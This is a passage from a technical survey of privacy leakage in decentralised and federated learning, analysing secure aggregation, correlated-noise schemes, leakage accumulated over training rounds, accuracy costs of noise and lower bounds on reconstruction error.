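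When updates are independent and normal with equal variance, Elkordy and colleagues' main term for secure aggregation applies to each component separately. A component of $m$ nodes leaks $\tfrac12\log_2\frac{m}{m-1}$ bits per direction about each member's update, which is 0.5 bits at $m=2$ and 0.076 at $m=10$. The table shows how much component size can affect leakage with ten nodes.

| Network | Curious nodes | Sizes of honest components | Leakage per direction, in bits |
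|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | One | 9 | 0.085 |
| Ring | Two, opposite each other | 4 and 4 | 0.21 |
| Ring | Two, on either side of one node | 1 and 7 | Infinite for the isolated node; 0.11 for the others |
| Star | The hub | Nine of size 1 | Infinite |
| Every pair linked | Any five | 5 | 0.16 |

To test the effect of the network's shape, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier across networks with 10 nodes and 15 links, and let the coalition take over the best-connected nodes first. Networks that relied on a few hubs revealed more about who was in the training data than networks with evenly spread links. In a separate test, images reconstructed from a component's sum got worse as the component grew from 1 node to 16.

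The theorem's limit applies only if the separated groups of honest nodes share no secrets, though it is stated for every protocol that computes the exact sum. Suppose two honest nodes hold 4 and 3, and a curious node sits between them. If the honest nodes agreed on a secret mask of 50 beforehand, one can send 54 and the other −47. The curious node gets the correct total of 7 but can't tell how much came from each side. The pairwise masks in secure aggregation work this way. Honest nodes could also set up a mask by sending encrypted messages through the coalition, which would protect them unless the coalition could break the encryption.

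### Noise that cancels along each link

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, study a protocol that comes close to this minimum. It uses methods called ADMM and PDMM, which treat training as one optimisation problem with the constraint that neighbours' models must agree. Each end of a link keeps a running correction that pushes the two models together. If node $i$ has loss $f_i$, model $w_i$ and $d_i$ neighbours, its model in each round satisfies

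$$\nabla f_i(w_i) + \sum_j B_{ij}\,z_{i|j} + \rho\,d_i\,w_i = 0$$

Here $z_{i|j}$ is node $i$'s correction for its link with node $j$, $\rho$ is a constant, and $B_{ij}$ is +1 at one end of the link and −1 at the other.

The nodes choose random starting values for the corrections, with variance $\sigma_Z^2$, and exchange them once over encrypted channels. After that, they send only the changes, without encryption. A coalition that also taps every link can use these changes to work out how each model moves. Since all the models converge to the same one, the coalition also knows where they end up and can calculate every model in every round. The only remaining unknowns in the equation are the honest nodes' gradients and the starting values on links between honest nodes.

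Suppose the honest component consists of nodes A and B, with gradients 5 and 3. The starting value is 100 at A's end of the link, where the sign is positive, and 60 at B's end, where it is negative. The coalition can calculate three things:

- **Noisy gradients.** These are 5 + 100 = 105 for A and 3 − 60 = −57 for B.
- **The component's sum.** The messages reveal the difference between the starting values, 40, though not the values themselves. The noisy gradients add up to 48, and subtracting 40 leaves the true sum, 8.
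- **Changes between rounds.** If the gradients become 4 and 2.5, the noisy gradients become 104 and −57.5. The noise is the same in both rounds, so the coalition learns that the gradients changed by exactly −1 and −0.5.

If the starting values vary enough, the noisy gradients add nothing to the other two items. Yu and colleagues summarise this as

$$I_{\text{centralised}} \;\ge\; I_{\text{decentralised}} \;\ge\; I_{\text{sums and changes}}$$

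The first inequality becomes an equality when $\sigma_Z^2=0$, because the noisy gradients are then exact. The second approaches equality only as $\sigma_Z^2$ goes to infinity.

### How strong is this result?

The centralised system on the left of the inequality has no secure aggregation, so the coalition sees every participant's gradient in every round. This makes it a weak baseline for decentralised training to beat. The proof also treats the gradients as the same in both systems, although the models follow different paths during training. Strictly, it shows only that a coalition learns no more than it would if it saw every gradient from the same decentralised run.

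The coalition learns the changes in the gradients exactly, so for continuous data both sides of the inequality are usually infinite and comparing them doesn't show which system leaks more. The comparison makes sense only for digital data.

The claim that a coalition learns only sums and changes requires very large noise. With finite noise, the noisy gradients still carry some information.

Large noise also disrupts the start of training. Suppose a node with one neighbour has the loss $\tfrac12(w-5)^2$, and $\rho=0.4$. Its first model is $w=3.6$ if the starting value is zero, but $w=-711$ if the starting value is 1,000. The method still converges for suitable convex problems, but convergence is not guaranteed for a neural network.

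Yu and colleagues argue that a little noise is enough in practice. In tests on MNIST, noise with a variance of 0.00001 made images reconstructed from the noisy gradients worse than those reconstructed from the sums or the changes, without reducing accuracy. This result, like any failed attack, is only weak evidence that few bits leak.

Changes in the gradients can be enough to reveal the input. In the linear layer from the beginning of this report, the input is (2, −1). If the error signal falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the weight gradient changes by (−0.4, 0.2) and the bias gradient by −0.2. Dividing the weight change by the bias change gives the input, (2, −1). Yu and colleagues use this division to show that decentralised and centralised training leak equally in logistic regression when each node has one example.

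They report that decentralised training has a clear advantage for neural networks. Gradient inversion produced worse images from it in tests with several networks, datasets and attacks, and membership inference was also less successful. The advantage shrank as more nodes joined the coalition and vanished when only one honest node was left. However, some of the advantage comes from the choice of attack. Their main tests used a two-layer network whose first layer is fully connected. If that layer has bias terms, as is usual, the same division recovers the input exactly when a node has a single example. The attack they used does not use this division and instead searches for an image whose gradient matches.

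Even with unlimited noise, the protocol hides only one constant vector per node. The coalition knows how a node's gradient differs between any two models in the run, so it knows the gradient at each model up to that vector. Gao and colleagues' random weights have a similar weakness.

### Adding secure aggregation to the comparison

Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, compare centralised and decentralised averaging, each with and without secure aggregation. When decentralised averaging uses secure aggregation, a node sees only the weighted average over its neighbourhood. They assume one curious node and independent, normally distributed gradients, and calculate how much information about the other nodes leaks to that node on average.

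For a server with secure aggregation and $n$ participants, the result is the same as for an honest component of $n-1$ nodes. The published formula has an extra factor of $2\pi e$ inside the logarithm, which should cancel. With ten nodes, it would give 2.13 bits instead of 0.085. The correct values for a curious node with four neighbours, all with equal weight, are:

| System | Leakage about each of the 4 neighbours, in bits | About each of the 5 others | Average |
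|---|---|---|---|
| Server, no secure aggregation | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Decentralised, no secure aggregation | Infinite | 0 | Infinite, but only 4 of 9 exposed |
| Decentralised, secure aggregation | 0.21 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Server, secure aggregation | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.085 |

The averages in the last two rows are close, but the neighbours in the decentralised system leak more than twice as much as anyone in the centralised one. In gradient-inversion tests with ten nodes and three image datasets, reconstruction quality followed the same order as the table. Adding links made the decentralised system leak more without secure aggregation and less with it.

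The zeros in the table cover only one exchange. After several exchanges, El Mrini and colleagues' attack can reach more distant nodes. They point out that secure aggregation doesn't stop it, because each exchange still gives the attacker a new weighted sum.

A coalition can also get around secure aggregation between neighbours. Pasquini and colleagues describe two colluding nodes whose neighbourhoods are identical except for one victim. If one node's neighbourhood adds up to 12 and the other's to 9, the victim's value is 3. This coalition learns more than the minimum in Li and colleagues' theorem, which is the sum over the honest component.

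Ji and colleagues object that Pasquini and colleagues assume an uncompromised server, although people often choose decentralised learning because they have no trusted server. They also question the membership test and found that two such tests gave inconsistent results for the same systems. The first objection is reasonable if the alternative is a server that sees every update. But with secure aggregation, participants don't have to trust an honest-but-curious server with their individual updates.

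The papers' results therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Plain averaging exposes updates to neighbours and sometimes to distant nodes. Noise that is added on the links and cancels out can prevent some of this exposure. None of these papers shows a decentralised method that leaks less than a server with properly working secure aggregation. A decentralised network's main privacy advantage is over a server that receives individual updates, and this advantage is largest when each curious node has few neighbours and the honest nodes stay connected.

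### Noise that only partly cancels

Noise that cancels completely leaves the exact sum exposed. To protect the sum as well, each node can add some independent noise that doesn't cancel. DECOR, a 2024 method that Rodio, Chen and Larsson (2025) describe in *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise*, combines the two. Node $i$ adds

$$v_i = u_i + \sum_{j}v_{ij}, \qquad v_{ij}=-v_{ji}$$

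where $u_i$ is its independent noise and $v_{ij}$ is noise that it shares with neighbour $j$, which cancels like the masks in secure aggregation. The two neighbours can agree on a secret seed once, then use it to generate the same random numbers in every round.

Suppose two nodes have updates 5 and 3. They share a noise value of 70, which the first node adds and the second subtracts, and they also add independent noise of 2 and −1, respectively. They send 77 and −68. The average of these messages is 4.5, close to the true average of 4, although neither message is close to the sender's update.

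A coalition knows the seeds for its own links and can subtract the noise they generate. It can't subtract the noise on links between honest nodes, but it can cancel that noise by adding up the messages from an honest component, which leaves only the independent noise. If the shared noise is very large, and each update and the independent noise have variance 1, an attacker who knows all but one of the updates learns the following about the remaining one.

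| Size of honest component | Noise variance left in the component's sum | Leakage per direction, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With independent noise alone, each of ten nodes would need a noise variance of 10 to reduce leakage to 0.069 bits. The average of their updates would then have a noise variance of 1, compared with 0.1 for the correlated scheme. But if a coalition surrounds a node in the correlated scheme, only that node's own independent noise protects it.

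This tenfold improvement assumes that the nodes average over the whole network. In a sparse network, one exchange doesn't fully cancel the shared noise. In the earlier line of three nodes, if the first node adds 70 and the middle one subtracts 70, the noise in their models after one exchange is 23.3, 0 and −23.3. The noise still adds up to zero, but it disturbs the individual models.

Rodio and colleagues therefore allow noise to be correlated between any two nodes, not just neighbours. They describe it by a covariance matrix $R$, whose entries give the variance of each node's noise and how it varies with everyone else's. Someone who knows all the updates except node $i$'s can work out everyone else's noise, which helps predict node $i$'s. The variance that remains is $1/(R^{-1})_{ii}$, so for an update with variance $P$, the leakage is at most

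$$\tfrac12\log_2\big(1+P\,(R^{-1})_{ii}\big)$$

in each direction. Their method, CorN-DSGD, sets a limit on $(R^{-1})_{ii}$ and finds the matrix that leaves the least noise in the models after one exchange. They phrase the privacy limit as differential privacy, but it depends on the same quantity. The matrix must be invertible, because otherwise some combination of messages would contain no noise at all.

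For the line of three nodes, suppose the remaining variance must be at least 1 for every node. After one exchange, the total variance in the three models is 1.44 with independent noise, 1.18 with the best pairwise noise, and 1.10 with the best noise of any kind. In experiments, Rodio and colleagues found that CorN-DSGD cancelled more noise than the pairwise method and trained more accurate models at the same level of privacy, especially in weakly connected networks.

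The simplest version of CorN-DSGD has a serious weakness against insiders. Every node calculates its own noise from the same seed and matrix $R$, so any curious participant can calculate every other node's noise and remove all of it, including the part that is independent between nodes. Rodio and colleagues design this version to protect against outside eavesdroppers and discuss curious participants separately. Giving each pair of nodes its own seed limits what one participant can remove, but also restricts the possible correlations.

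### Does mixing itself add protection?

In *Private Decentralized Optimization with Noise Reduction and Bias Correction*, Fan, Luo and Zhang (2026) present an algorithm in which each node adds noise to its update and its neighbours then average the result with others. They show that the averaging gives no extra protection against an observer who sees every message. Such an observer knows the starting model and the averaging weights, so they can repeat every averaging step and recover each node's noisy update by comparing the node's model with its next message. All the protection therefore comes from the noise and from the node's secret random choice of training records.

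The remark appears in an appendix and concerns one algorithm, but the reason for it applies more widely. Averaging messages after the observer has seen them doesn't remove any information from the observer's view. If a node's independent noise has the same variance as its update, the noisy update can leak half a bit per direction to this observer, however many nodes the network has.

Mixing can help protect an update from someone who sees only part of the traffic, because a distant node receives the update only after other nodes have mixed it with their own noisy updates. An eavesdropper on the sender's link still receives it before any mixing. Fan and colleagues cite methods that rely on an observer's restricted view to prove stronger privacy guarantees.

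## What does noise cost in accuracy and convergence over many rounds?

Each noisy update leaks a limited amount of information, but a participant sends one every round, and a curious server can keep them all. To keep total leakage within a fixed budget, the participant has to add more noise to each update when training runs for more rounds. The extra noise makes the model less accurate, and no algorithm avoids this loss of accuracy entirely.

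### Leakage adds up over rounds

Write $D$ for a participant's data and $U_t$ for its noisy update in round $t$. The chain rule splits the total leakage into one term per round:

$$I(D;U_1,\dots,U_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(D;U_t\mid U_1,\dots,U_{t-1})$$

If every term is at most $\kappa$ bits, then $T$ rounds leak at most $T\kappa$ bits.

Each term measures the information a new update leaks to an observer who has kept all the earlier ones. The Gaussian limit still applies to this observer if the participant draws independent noise every round. The leakage is the observer's uncertainty about the new update minus the uncertainty due to the new noise, and earlier updates can only reduce the former while leaving the latter unchanged. Without independence, the noise could cancel between rounds, as it does between colluding processors that receive opposite noise.

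The sum can overstate the leakage when different rounds carry the same information. Suppose a participant sends the same number twice, with variance 1 and fresh noise of variance 1 each time. The first message leaks at most 0.5 bits, and the two together leak at most 0.79. Averaging $T$ noisy copies leaves noise with variance $\sigma^2/T$, so the limit for all of them is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{TP}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

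A hundred copies leak at most 3.3 bits, although the individual limits add up to 50 bits. Tan and colleagues equate the total leakage with the sum of the per-round terms, each conditioned only on the current model, but the sum is an upper limit.

*ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain rule to the coordinates of each update as well as to the rounds. Participants split each update into pieces and send each piece to a different participant for averaging, so no single observer sees a whole update. They can also drop most of the coordinates at random to save bandwidth. Leakage is then at most the number of values an observer sees multiplied by the most that any one value can reveal.

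For a model with 61,706 parameters, 250 rounds and 50 participants doing the averaging, one observer sees about 1,229 values. Fenoglio and colleagues estimated the leakage per value, with a maximum of 0.517 bits and a median of 0.177. At the maximum, the total is 636 bits about a participant's 64 MNIST images. For an observer who saw every coordinate in every round, the same calculation gives about 8 million bits, 20 times the size of the uncompressed images.

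ERIS adds no noise of its own. The estimate treats the random choice of training batch as Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates, but there are only finitely many ways to choose 16 images from 64. The 636 bits are therefore an estimate that depends on this noise model, as Fenoglio and colleagues acknowledge, not a guaranteed limit.

### Noise once or noise in every round?

A participant can avoid this accumulation by adding noise to its records once and training on the same noisy version $\widetilde D$ in every round. The updates from all rounds together then leak at most $I(D;\widetilde D)$ about the original records $D$.

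If a participant has 1,000 independent data values with variance 1 and can leak at most 100 bits in total, noise with a variance of 6.7 is enough when it is added once. If the participant adds fresh noise to the same values in each of 100 rounds, the noise variance must be 100 times as large, about 672, because an attacker could average the copies.

Noise in the data can bias the model, and more training doesn't remove the bias. Suppose $y=2x$ and $x$ has variance 1. With noise of variance 6.7 on $x$, linear regression gives a slope of about $2/(1+6.7)=0.26$ instead of 2. Redrawing the noise every round requires a larger variance for the same budget, which reduces the slope to 0.003. The server can use the noise variance to correct the gradient for this bias, as in training with coded data, but random errors remain.

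Noise on the updates averages to zero, so it doesn't cause this kind of bias. It hurts accuracy and convergence because it has to be added in every round.

### Longer training needs more noise

Suppose an update has 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1, and the participant allows 100 bits in total. Over 100 rounds, that leaves 1 bit per round, or 0.001 bits per coordinate. The required noise variance is

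$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{2^{0.002}-1}\approx 721$$

Over 400 rounds, each round gets a quarter of a bit and the variance rises to about 2,885. When the noise is large, the general rule for $d$ coordinates with variance $P$ and a total budget of $B$ bits is

$$\sigma^2\approx 0.72\,\frac{d\,P\,T}{B}$$

Differential privacy leads to the same dependence on the number of rounds. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DP-CSGP*, study nodes that each train on one randomly chosen record per round. To protect every record, a node needs a noise variance of

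$$\sigma^2=\frac{c^2\,G^2\,T\ln(1/\delta)}{J^2\varepsilon^2}$$

where $J$ is the number of records at the node, $G$ is the maximum length of a gradient and $c$ is a constant. Four times as many rounds again require four times the variance. But a node with ten times as many records needs only a hundredth of the variance, because training uses each record less often.

### The error floor

To see what this noise does to the model, suppose a server averages noisy gradients from $n$ participants. The average noise has variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. Let the combined loss be strongly convex, with curvature between $\mu$ and $L$, and let $w^*$ be the best model. With a step size $\eta$ of at most $1/L$, a step without noise multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by at most $1-\eta\mu$. The noise is independent of the current model and averages to zero, so it simply adds its own variance:

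$$\mathbb{E}\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le(1-\eta\mu)^2\,\mathbb{E}\|w_t-w^*\|^2+\frac{\eta^2 d\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

Applying this $T$ times and summing the geometric series gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_T-w^*\|^2\le(1-\eta\mu)^{2T}\|w_0-w^*\|^2+\frac{\eta\,d\,\sigma^2}{n\mu(2-\eta\mu)}$$

The first term is the error left from the starting point, which shrinks geometrically over the rounds. The second is an error floor that more rounds can't lower. It is proportional to the dimension and the noise variance, and roughly proportional to the step size.

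With a fixed leakage budget, more rounds raise the floor because $\sigma^2$ grows with $T$. Suppose there are 100 participants with the 1,000-coordinate updates and 100-bit budgets from the example above. Participant $i$ has the loss $\tfrac12\|w-c_i\|^2$, so its gradient is $w-c_i$ and the curvature is 1 in every direction. Each coordinate of $c_i$ has variance 1, and training starts at a squared distance of 1 from the optimum in each coordinate. The table gives the expected squared error per coordinate at the end of training.

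| Rounds | Noise variance | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.01 | Step size $1/t$ in round $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 180 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 721 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.072 |
| 200 | 1,442 | 0.76 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| 400 | 2,885 | 1.52 | 0.15 | 0.072 |

With a step size of 0.1, 400 rounds produce a worse model than no training. With a step size of 0.01, the error falls until about 200 rounds and then rises. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments with differentially private logistic regression. The error fell at first, but under the stricter of two privacy settings, it rose sharply after about 100 iterations.

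The formula gives an upper bound on the error, and the true error can be lower for losses with uneven curvature. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) precisely describes how both error and privacy loss change while linear regression is trained by noisy gradient descent.

### Smaller steps and uneven budgets

In the last column of the table, the final error does not depend on the number of rounds, $T$. With a step size of $1/t$, the first step completely removes the effect of the starting point, so the final error is exactly the average of the noise from all $T$ rounds. The variance of this average is $\sigma^2/(nT)$, and because $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $T$, the $T$ cancels.

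A fixed step size can reach the same error if the participant divides its budget unevenly. Later steps shrink the error from early noise, so the participant can add more noise early and save most of the budget for the end. The best division makes the noise variance in round $t$ proportional to $(1-\eta\mu)^{-(T-t)}$. With 100 rounds and a step size of 0.1, the variance falls from about 2.4 million in the first round to 72 in the last. The final error is 0.072, compared with 0.38 for an even division of the same budget.

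For this loss, sending many updates has no advantage. If each participant used its whole budget on one noisy copy of $c_i$, the error would be 0.067. Other losses require gradients at many models, so a single message isn't enough. Neural network losses are also not strongly convex, and very large noise in the early rounds could push training to a point it doesn't recover from.

Reaching the target in fewer rounds also reduces leakage, which is why FedAvg leaked less in total than FedSGD in the MNIST experiments of Elkordy and colleagues.

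### What more participants recover

The error floor is inversely proportional to the number of participants. With 10,000 participants instead of 100, it would fall from 0.072 to 0.00072, with the same leakage budget per participant.

Secure aggregation can achieve the same reduction with only 100 participants. The server can recover only the sum, so each participant can add a hundredth of the usual noise variance, and the noise in the sum is still enough to protect any one update. However, if half of the other participants collude with the server and subtract their noise, only half of the intended variance remains. Correlated noise can provide a similar reduction without a server.

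For losses that aren't convex, the theory promises less. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of their decentralised method by a multiple of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n\,J\,\varepsilon}$$

so four times as many nodes halve the bound. This matches the best known rate for systems with a server, even though their nodes compress their messages and communicate only with neighbours.

*Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air* points out that adjusting transmission power to cancel the channel's distortions isn't always desirable in over-the-air aggregation, where the radio channel supplies some of the noise.

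### Can a better method avoid the cost?

*Privacy Aware Learning* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) proves that some reduction in accuracy is unavoidable. In its setting, $n$ people each hold one record $X_i$, and the learner sees only a disguised version $Z_i$. The disguise must satisfy $I(X_i;Z_i)\le I^*$ for every allowed data distribution. The learner wants to minimise a convex loss with $d$ parameters, and its *excess risk* is the gap between its expected loss on new data and the lowest possible expected loss.

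For any estimator, some loss in the class they consider leads to an excess risk of at least

$$a\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{I^*}}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

where $a$ depends on the class of losses and the permitted parameters. They also describe a disguise with which ordinary stochastic gradient descent achieves this rate up to a constant factor. No estimator can therefore improve on the dependence on $d$, $I^*$ and $n$.

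Without the information limit, the excess risk would be proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so the limit has about the same effect as reducing the number of people from $n$ to $nI^*/d$. If a model has 1,000 parameters and each person may reveal one bit, a million people provide about the same accuracy as a thousand who reveal everything. Duchi and colleagues explain intuitively that a record with $d$ dimensions contains about $d$ bits, so the learner receives only a fraction $I^*/d$ of the information. In their corresponding result for differential privacy, the effective number of people is $n\varepsilon^2/d$.

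The example with 100 participants is similar. Even without noise, the average of 100 values $c_i$ estimates the population mean with a squared error of 0.01 per coordinate. The noise raises this error to 0.082, which is what about 12 participants would have without noise. The rule $nI^*/d$ gives 10 participants.

The theorem covers the hardest loss in a class, so some problems can be easier, such as those whose gradients vary in only a few directions. The proof for mutual information also assumes that people communicate through disguised gradients, which is true of most federated learning but not of every protocol.

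A second lower bound concerns DP-SGD, the common form of differentially private training that clips each example's gradient. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) analyses a single pass over shuffled data and proves that the noise and a worst-case attacker's advantage over random guessing can't both be small. In its experiments, the noise levels implied by this bound already reduced test accuracy substantially.

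### Tan and colleagues' experiments

Tan and colleagues tested noise on the training data using CIFAR-10, CelebA (faces), SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They resized all images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet10 for 10,000 steps. The budgets were 50, 100, 200 and 300 nats (72, 144, 289 and 433 bits) per step.

Accuracy rose with the budget for every dataset and network, and so did the quality of reconstructed images. For the Natural Channel, which adds equal noise in every direction, the next table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio of images that a gradient-inversion attack reconstructed, averaged over 30 images per dataset. Higher values mean closer copies, and an increase of 10 means a tenfold reduction in squared error. Each cell lists the results at 50 nats, at 300 nats and without noise.

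| Dataset | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6; 11.3; 15.0 | 7.0; 9.6; 12.7 | 9.2; 12.3; 13.8 | 12.9; 13.4; 17.5 |
| CelebA | 7.4; 12.6; 14.0 | 6.4; 8.7; 10.8 | 9.4; 11.6; 12.7 | 11.1; 11.6; 15.7 |
| SVHN | 9.9; 17.7; 19.1 | 8.8; 15.6; 17.4 | 10.6; 17.5; 18.9 | 14.9; 17.3; 25.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10.4; 14.5; 14.5 | 8.8; 9.4; 9.8 | 8.0; 9.5; 9.2 | 8.1; 9.3; 11.0 |

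The effect of a given budget depends on the network and dataset. For LeNet, a 50-nat budget on CIFAR-10 increased the squared error about 5.5 times compared with no noise, while a 300-nat budget on Fashion-MNIST made almost no difference. The attack on VGG16 was so poor on Fashion-MNIST that it did slightly worse without noise than with the 300-nat budget. On CIFAR-10, the choice of network mattered as much as the budget, because the attack recovered better images from ResNet10 at 50 nats than from VGG16 at 300.

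Tan and colleagues then fixed the budget at 300 nats per step and varied the number of steps from about 1,700 to 10,000. More steps improved both the model and the reconstructions. This is consistent with the error floor because the total budget grew with the number of steps. If they had kept the total fixed, adding steps would have required more noise.

### What do these budgets add up to?

The total leakage depends on how often training uses a record and whether the noise is fresh each time, which Tan and colleagues don't specify. If a participant adds noise once, a 300-nat budget limits the leakage about one photograph to 433 bits over all of training.

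If it draws fresh noise each time and uses the photograph in 100 steps, the limits add up to about 43,300 bits. This is more than the 24,576 bits in an uncompressed colour photograph of this size, so the sum guarantees nothing. The formula for repeated copies gives a much lower limit of about 6,900 bits for 100 noisy copies, no matter how the 300 nats are divided among the photograph's 3,072 values. The same limit applies to what the updates reveal about that photograph, by the data processing inequality.

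### The comparison with DP-SGD

Tan and colleagues compared their method with DP-SGD and with DP-PSAC, a variant that adapts the clipping to each example. They used LeNet on all four datasets and plotted accuracy against a combined protection score. Adding equal noise in every direction gave the best trade-off. DP-SGD and DP-PSAC were better at preventing membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, but worse at preventing reconstruction.

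The combined score favours methods that prevent reconstruction. It averages the relative improvements in the membership attack's AUC (where 0.5 means random guessing) and in the inverse of the reconstruction error. Lowering the AUC from 0.7 to 0.5 fully protects against that attack but counts as only a 29% improvement, while quadrupling the reconstruction error counts as a 75% improvement.

The leakage limits in this comparison aren't equivalent either. Tan and colleagues chose noise levels that they calculated would give DP-SGD capacities of 100, 200, 300 and 1,500 nats. As shown earlier, these figures are twice the correct limits and cover a whole batch of 64 examples, whereas the budgets for data noise apply to each record. At the setting labelled 100 nats, where $\varepsilon$ is 1.7, DP-SGD leaks at most 0.78 nats about each example in a step, while data noise can leak up to 100 nats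 about each record. The experiment therefore compares how well the methods resisted particular attacks, but it doesn't show that data noise gives better accuracy for the same guaranteed leakage.

The advantage in training time is clearer. This table gives the time for 25 epochs.

| Model parameters | No protection | DP-SGD | Noise on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 283 s | 445 s | 313 s |
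| 4.9 million | 624 s | 1,397 s | 651 s |
| 35.9 million | 374 s | 1,024 s | 406 s |
| 134 million | 582 s | 3,403 s | 613 s |

For the largest model, DP-SGD took nearly six times as long as unprotected training, while data noise increased training time by 5%. DP-SGD is slow mainly because it clips every example's gradient separately. A participant that clips only its complete update before adding noise avoids most of this slowdown, although its privacy guarantee then covers the update as a whole.

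### Recent measurements of accuracy and leakage

Noise can ruin a model before it stops an attack. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2026) describes an attack that uses a generative image model to guide its reconstructions towards realistic pictures. The image model was trained on ImageNet, so the attacker needs no pictures from the private dataset. The attack targeted a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with FedAvg, where participants added Gaussian noise to their updates.

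| Standard deviation of the noise | Model accuracy | Structural similarity of reconstructions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.3% | 0.621 |
| 0.0001 | 68.4% | 0.618 |
| 0.001 | 59.8% | 0.469 |
| 0.002 | 10.0% | 0.306 |
| 0.01 | 10.0% | 0.070 |

The smallest amount of noise lowered accuracy by two percentage points and barely affected the attack. At a noise level of 0.002, the model did no better than random guessing among ten classes, but the reconstructions still somewhat resembled the originals. Converting these figures into bits would require the variance of the updates. But raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowers the Gaussian limit by at most 3.3 bits in each direction, so a large initial leak can remain large.

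*Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism* (2026) found a more gradual trade-off with a method that combines noise and compression. Accuracy rose as $\varepsilon$ increased from 0.5 to 5, but most of the gain came before 2.5. $\delta$ was 0.015, which is a weak guarantee for a dataset with thousands of records. With Laplace noise, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 500 to 5,000, which is too high for the guarantee to mean much, and accuracy even fell slightly at around 4,000.

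Fenoglio and colleagues measured membership inference alongside accuracy. Each participant had between 4 and 128 training examples, which partly explains the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy followed by the attack's accuracy, and an attack accuracy of 50% is equivalent to guessing. The noise provides differential privacy at $\varepsilon=10$, and the ERIS results are without compression.

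| Dataset | FedAvg without noise | FedAvg with noise | ERIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 79.6%; 68.2% | 54.0%; 50.6% | 79.3%; 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9%; 68.5% | 19.0%; 63.4% | 34.8%; 63.0% |
| MNIST | 88.9%; 65.1% | 61.0%; 57.2% | 88.9%; 56.1% |

On film reviews, noise reduced the attack almost to guessing, but it also left the model close to guessing at its only task, telling positive reviews from negative ones. Some of the apparent protection may reflect how little the model learned.

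ERIS preserved accuracy because splitting the updates doesn't change their average. Its results assume an attacker who sees only one piece of each update, whereas the attacker on FedAvg sees the whole update. When participants who do the averaging collude, they can combine their pieces, and the upper limit on leakage grows in proportion to their number. If all of them collude, splitting the updates provides no protection.

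## Does a small number of bits mean the data are safe?

Whether a small number of bits is safe depends on how much the attacker needs to learn. One bit is enough to reveal whether training used someone's record, while several hundred may be too few to reconstruct a photograph. A limit in bits also applies only to the average leakage, so a protocol that usually reveals nothing can meet the limit even if it occasionally reveals all the data.

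### How accurate can a reconstruction be?

Tan and colleagues prove that limited leakage forces a minimum error on every reconstruction. Let $D$ be a record with $d$ values, $W$ everything the attacker has seen, and $\widehat D(W)$ the attacker's reconstruction. With the information measured in nats,

$$\frac1d\,\mathbb{E}\|D-\widehat D(W)\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{e^{2h(D)/d}}{2\pi e}\;e^{-2I(D;W)/d}$$

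The first factor depends only on the data, and the second shrinks as the leakage grows. The proof has three steps:

1. After seeing $W$, the attacker has $h(D)-I(D;W)$ nats of uncertainty left. This can't exceed the entropy of a normal distribution with the same covariance.
2. For a given total variance, a normal distribution has the most entropy when the variance is equal in every direction. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $\tfrac d2\ln(2\pi e\,v)$, where $v$ is the average variance left in each value.
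3. The best reconstruction is the average of the records that are still possible, weighted by their probabilities. Its mean squared error is $v$, so no attack can do better, and solving for $v$ gives the theorem.

For one normally distributed value with variance 1, sent with noise of variance 1, the leakage is 0.35 nats and the theorem gives a minimum error of 0.5. The best reconstruction, half the noisy value, has exactly this error.

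In their main tests, Tan and colleagues used colour photographs with 3,072 values each and budgets of up to 300 nats per step. At 300 nats, the second factor is $e^{-600/3072}=0.82$, so after a single step the bound is 82% of its value with no leakage. Over 10,000 steps, the budgets add up to 3 million nats and the bound falls almost to zero. The table shows how much the result depends on the way training uses the noise.

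| Noise and accounting | Leakage limit for one photograph, in nats | Share of the no-leakage bound that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added once and reused | 300 | 82% |
| Fresh noise, photograph used 100 times, limit for repeated copies | 4,790 | 4.4% |
| Fresh noise, photograph used 100 times, budgets added up | 30,000 | $3\times10^{-9}$ |
| Budgets added up over all 10,000 steps | 3,000,000 | About $10^{-848}$ |

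The summed budget therefore can't explain any protection that Tan and colleagues measured after thousands of steps. Reusing the same noisy photographs would explain it better, but they don't say whether they did this.

Even 82% of the first factor may be very small. The factor equals the data's variance only if the values are independent, normal and equally variable. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, which makes the factor much smaller. If one pixel is always black, as the corner pixels are in MNIST, $h(D)$ is minus infinity and the bound is zero even when nothing leaks.

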